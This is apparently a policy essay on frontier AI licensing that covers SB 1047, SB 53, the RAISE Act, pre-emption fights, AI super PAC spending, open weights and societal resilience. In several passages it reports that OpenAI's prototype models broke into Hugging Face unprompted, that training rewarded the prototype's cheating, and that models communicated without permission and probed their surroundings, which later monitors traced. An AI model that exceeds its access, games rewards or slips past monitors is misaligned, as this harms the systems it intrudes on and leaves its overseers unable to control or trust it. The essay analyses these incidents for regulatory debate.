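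On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that using it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. This objection is serious because OpenAI's own investigation found that such training had rewarded some of the prototype's cheating.

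The biologists' pause of 1974 worked much better than one company's delay is likely to. But it covered only some experiments and lasted months, most of the scientists relied on public grants, and nobody stood to gain or lose billions of dollars. OpenAI seems to accept that companies can't manage a pause alone. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government measures that would change the labs' incentives and help them monitor one another.

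### Can anyone weigh a dangerous model?

A hazard scale for AI has no measurable threshold comparable to the 8.4 grams of plutonium used in nuclear safety rules. In the analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan expected the missing measures, such as one for loss of control, to take several years to develop, but the November framework gives its agencies six months to develop the whole scale.

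Parts of one could be ready in that time. Testers can already count how many steps of a simulated cyberattack a model completes, so a level for hacking seems feasible. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers have published policies with thresholds at which a capability would become severely dangerous and require new safeguards. The companies set these thresholds themselves, but agencies could use them as a starting point. The NIH assigned containment levels in 1976 without knowing how dangerous gene splicing was. It guessed cautiously and relaxed the rules over the next few years as experiments proved safer than people had feared.

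Loss of control is much harder to rate. After the attack, OpenAI built monitors that could trace how often its models had communicated without permission or probed their surroundings during training. A hazard level could use these measurements, but OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what to look for, and they might miss different behavior in a future model. For now it would be safer to base that part of the scale on circumstances an examiner can check, such as whether a model can hack and whether its machines have any connection to the internet.

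### Laboratories in other countries

An American rule could prevent an accident in California even though it wouldn't bind a laboratory in China. The attack on Hugging Face came from an American company's test, and nothing a foreign developer did would have made it more or less likely. The SARS cases in Beijing were likewise a good reason to improve safety at the institute involved, regardless of how other countries ran theirs.

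The objection is much stronger against limits on capability. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be able to do what its prototype did. Hugging Face investigated the break-in with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, because the safeguards on other providers' models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A limit on American models wouldn't restrict models like GLM 5.2.

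Belfield would deal with this by selling advanced chips only to countries that regulate frontier training and let an international agency check that they do. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons similarly accepted inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips can be smuggled, and in December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips that may have reached China through a customer.

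### The reactors that nobody built

Nuclear regulation may have caused more deaths than it prevented. Our World in Data puts deaths from coal power, mostly from air pollution, at about 25 per terawatt-hour of electricity, and deaths from nuclear power at about 0.03, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If safety rules stopped a utility from building a reactor and the utility burned coal instead, the rules led to about 200 deaths a year.

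It is hard to know how often that happened. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, but demand for electricity had also slowed and interest rates had risen. A 2020 study of American reactor construction costs by Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety rules were one of several causes of the increase, including falling productivity on building sites. Even if safety rules were responsible for only a modest share of the cancellations, they would still account for many deaths.

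The objection counts most against prior approval of training runs, because a refusal or a long wait would block or delay every use of the model. It has less force against hazard levels and resident examiners, which probably aren't the main reason reactors are slow to build. Gene splicing is a counterexample. Human insulin made by modified bacteria went on sale in the United States within about six years of the NIH's guidelines, which the NIH had by then loosened several times. An AI law could prompt similar revisions by requiring the regulator to justify each rule again every two years or let it lapse.

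## The campaign by developers and investors against licensing

People who expect AI rules to do more harm than good often point to nuclear power, and some of them have the money to campaign against such rules. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, blames the precautionary principle for stopping reactor construction and fears it will stop AI development too. Since 2024, investors and developers have fought AI bills in California and New York, asked Congress to override state laws and paid for election campaigns. The state bills wouldn't have required a licence, and some developers supported them.

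### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing to train. Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

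The developer would have decided for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, without asking anyone's permission. The bill's nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance, but not individual models. The attorney general could have sued after a violation, and if the violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, those maximums would be $100 million and $300 million.

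OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that regulating frontier AI should be left to the federal government, fifteen months after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

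Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, reproduced in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (Mowshowitz, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that its rules didn't depend on whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Mowshowitz doesn't believe the first reason, because Newsom had earlier worried about a "chilling effect" on small companies and would have been even less likely to sign a bill that covered them.

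### The laws that passed

Newsom's next decision supports Mowshowitz's reading. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, whose main duties also apply only to the largest developers. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't forbid releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

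New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiations, and a later amendment brought it closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

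| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing to train | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Outside audit | Every year | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used outside evaluators | Optional, with similar disclosure |
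| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Legislators removed mandatory outside audits from both of the later bills. CSIS found that the RAISE Act originally required them but lost the requirement after "fierce opposition", while California legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Illinois has since made such audits compulsory. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals have failed and that those that passed mostly match what the industry already does.

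The change to incident reporting may matter more. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Legislators limited some of SB 53's categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The break-in at Hugging Face might well have been reportable under SB 1047, but it probably isn't under SB 53, which defines an incident much as Anthropic's framework does.

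### Overriding the states

Companies that lose in a state capital can still ask Congress to override state law with federal law, which is called pre-emption. In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. By November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pre-empt state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but they failed again.

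President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). A president can't repeal state AI laws, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them with a light-touch federal law.

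Democrats have been willing to accept pre-emption of state laws, at least temporarily, in exchange for federal safety rules. The first draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, in June 2026, would have pre-empted state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). But by December, none of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress would override stronger state laws.

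The argument for pre-emption is reasonable. A developer sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state in effect sets the rules for all of them, and fifty sets of paperwork would waste time. But the frontier laws passed so far are very similar, and California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents. The 2025 proposal would also have blocked state laws and put no federal safety standard in their place, which is very different from harmonising the rules.

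### What the money bought

In August 2025, opponents of state regulation launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It started with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and one set of national rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that it also aims to punish lawmakers who push state rules.

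Public First, a rival network that supports stronger safeguards, followed within months. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that the money isn't spent on elections.

The biggest contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for opponents of regulation.

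Both networks then became much more cautious. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, calls this approach "back the winners" in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). The approach rewards friendly politicians and produces an impressive success rate, but it can't change who holds the seat.

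When the industry did spend on close races, it mostly lost. Leading the Future's largest general election expenditure supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Its committees spent $4.8 million on Graham by Stan's count, or nearly $4.1 million according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against a Colorado congressman who lost his seat, and $960,000 in a primary for an Alabama Republican who lost in November.

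AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. The widely quoted figure of $250 million includes cryptocurrency groups, which accounted for more than two-thirds of it and for the most expensive defeat, in Ohio.

These results can't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. But Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, so many of these candidates might have lost anyway. The ballot measures are better evidence of how voters see AI, because voters weren't choosing between parties. They rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures, though many may have been thinking about electricity bills and had no view on catastrophic risk. Altman had already said in October that AI money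 in politics was clearly not working.

The election doesn't guarantee stricter laws either. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, points out that a bill will still have to survive Trump's veto, and hopes this will produce a light-touch compromise.

### Who can afford to comply?

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen made the best-known version of the argument that regulation protects incumbents. He accused some AI executives of wanting "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that would be safe from startups and open-source competitors.

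If complying with a law costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a firm that earns $20 billion, 4% for one that earns $500 million, and 40% for a startup that earns $50 million. The startup would probably give up.

A size threshold changes the answer a lot. If the law applies only above $500 million in annual revenue, as the main duties of SB 53 do, the startup pays nothing and the burden is heaviest for a company just over the threshold. The strictest duties in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would start at $5 billion in revenue over three years, or about $1.7 billion a year, and $20 million is 1.2% of that annual figure. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so it could have covered a well-funded startup that earned nothing. But as Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047*, almost none of it applied to anyone who spent less than $100 million on computing for a model,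 and a company that can spend that much can also afford legal help.

Thresholds also let a dangerous model from a small company escape the rules, so Newsom's argument in 2024 was reasonable, whatever his motives. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may in future pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

The entrenchment argument is much stronger against prior approval than against the laws that passed. A startup with one product and enough cash for a year would spend a quarter of that cash waiting for a three-month review, while Google would still have its advertising revenue. Legislators could reduce this harm by giving small applicants priority, but they couldn't eliminate it.

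Regulatory capture, the bending of rules toward the interests of the firms they cover, can also weaken the rules, and so far that seems to be the more common result in AI. Three of the largest companies opposed SB 1047, which suggests they did not expect it to protect them. The provisions dropped from later bills were the ones that would have cost large developers the most.

### Open weights and China

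In August 2024 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that SB 1047 would "shackle open-source development". Li feared that programmers wouldn't build on a downloaded model if its original developer had to be able to switch it off. The final bill didn't require this, since the shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. (After the veto, Newsom asked Li to help design a replacement. Li had recently founded a startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz, which did not reassure the bill's supporters.)

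The bill also created a more serious problem for open-weight developers by making them responsible for unreasonable risks from modified copies of their models, including copies that other people had cheaply retrained. A company that publishes its model's weights can't watch for misuse and block it, as it could if the model stayed on its own servers, so it would have needed to show that the model was reasonably safe even after someone had removed the safeguards. Supporters can answer that a terrorist would do just that, and that the burden is heavier because the risk is harder to reverse. This seems right for the few models that could help with a bioweapon, but the same duty on every open model would take useful tools away from researchers and from companies like Hugging Face, which needed an open model to investigate an attack.

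In May 2025, two years after asking for a licensing agency, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead over China. If Chinese models are only a few months behind, a three-month review of every American model could erase much of that lead.

Whether regulation would weaken the country's lead over China depends on what the lead is for. A review before release delays sales, but the developer still has the model, and the government can use it for defence in the meantime. The country could lose more if someone stole the weights, and the proposed safety laws mostly require better protection against theft. Since 2023 China has also required security assessments and registration for many public chatbots, although its rules are largely about political content. The argument is stronger against limits on training, which would slow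 the development of new models and could shrink the lead unless China agreed to similar limits.

### Regulating uses

Another objection is that existing law already covers the harm. Fraud is illegal with or without a chatbot, and Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". David Sacks's preference for product liability over approval is similar, as is Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people use a model.

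This works for most everyday harms, but it works badly for a harm that is too large for anyone to pay for or that no person intended. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, so a law against misuse would have left nobody to punish. Mowshowitz adds that people will find the harmful uses of a capable model once it is public, and "You can't take the model back once that happens."

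He also thinks that regulating uses would be worse for the small companies Newsom wanted to protect. A law on frontier models affects perhaps five developers, while a law on uses affects every hospital, bank and shop that deploys AI. Legislators would also keep adding to the checks each of these organizations had to make. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, shared this fear and gave the example of California's contractors, who already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

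### What investors stand to lose

Many of the people making these arguments would lose money if AI companies had to wait for permission. A company has to pay for a data centre whether or not a regulator lets it sell what the data centre produces. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and a few items unrelated to AI.

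Anthropic has registered to sell shares to the public. Its November filing, cited in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute (Lévesque, 2026), shows an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, or about $3.7 billion in revenue a month. If a new model would raise monthly revenue by a tenth, delaying its release by three months would cost the company about $1.1 billion in revenue, nearly as much as its operating loss for the nine months.

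Stock markets do react to licensing when it closes off sales. In April 2025 Nvidia said it would take a $5.5 billion charge because the US government now required a licence to export its H20 chips to China. Its shares fell about 7% the next day, though the whole market also fell. A safety review would usually delay sales without ending them, so the effect on a developer should be smaller. The government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but the company had no publicly traded shares, so investors' reaction could not be measured from a share price.

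Venture investors have a particular reason to prefer speed. A fund that puts $100 million into a developer can lose no more than that, however much damage the developer's models do, but it could gain many times as much. This extends the judgment-proof problem from developers to their investors. The incentive doesn't make the investors' arguments wrong, and a pension fund that invests in a developer but also owns shares in banks and hospitals has good reason to want fewer cyberattacks.

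### Are the warnings marketing?

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The charge is plausible on its face. A company that says its model is too dangerous to release also implies that the model is very good, and rules based on the company's own safety practices would cost it less to follow than they would cost its rivals.

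But many of the people giving the same warnings have nothing to sell, including the doctors and most of the academics. Some of the claims are also easy to check. Hugging Face found intruders in its own computers before OpenAI knew about them, and programmers can confirm that the flaws Mythos Preview found in their software are real. The charge is more useful against statements that outsiders can't check, such as hints about what an unreleased model can do. And if the companies meant fear to win them customers and friendly politicians, it has worked badly with voters. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate AI systems that their makers say will automate jobs "and maybe kill us all".

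No single motive explains the companies' changes of position. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, called prior approval disastrous in 2025 and published a plan for compulsory government testing in 2026. Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future and then, in November 2026, joined Altman in proposing limits on how capable AI may become. Anthropic was lukewarm about SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53. In June 2026 it asked for the government to have the power to block models, but its own draft bill in October would have made that power hard to use. New evidence, such as Mythos and the summer's break-ins, explains some of these changes, and commercial interest probably explains some of the others.

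Lévesque is less charitable. The report compares three companies that promise to benefit humanity and finds that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and choose money whenever it conflicts with that promise. Google is an ordinary corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and is now a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider a stated social purpose as well as profit. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, with a trust meant to protect its mission.

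"All" may be slightly too strong, because Anthropic's six-week training delay in November had an obvious commercial cost. But outsiders have little power to hold either company to its promise. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its stated purpose, and shareholders are the people most likely to gain from the neglect. State attorneys general have some leverage over OpenAI because a nonprofit foundation still controls it. A member of the public who thinks a release endangers humanity cannot bring such a suit against either company. This is a good reason for legislators to put the promises they consider important into law.

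### If nobody can measure safety

Newsom also complained in his veto message that SB 1047 was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. This reflects the most difficult objection to licensing, that a regulator can't certify a model as safe if nobody knows how to measure its safety. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that testing a model alone can't show whether a persuasive email it writes is safe, because the model lacks the information to determine whether the sender is a legitimate business or a scammer.

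The example is good but doesn't cover every case. Breaking into a power station is dangerous in nearly any context, and testers can measure whether a model can do it. If nobody can show that a model is dangerous, nobody can show that it is safe either, so the dispute is again about who bears the burden of proof.

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) suggest a way to make progress without settling this. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* accepts that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argues that people and organisations change slowly and will set the pace of its effects. It calls societal resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience means withstanding an attack or accident wherever it comes from. For example, hospitals can keep backups that a hacker can't reach, companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences, and health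 agencies can test sewage for new viruses.

These measures work against foreign, stolen and open-weight models, which an American licence can't control, and they would be useful even if the worst fears about AI proved wrong. But they have limits, since a vaccine takes months, while software companies can repair a flaw in days. It is also hard to say what resilience would mean against a system that had escaped human control and was more capable than the people trying to stop it. The assumption that organisations set the pace is weakest for hacking, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for the victim to adopt AI.

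Resilience and review before release can reinforce each other, as they did when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first. But resilience has no natural lobby. A developer that paid for sewage testing would protect its rivals' customers as much as its own, so governments will have to provide most of the money.
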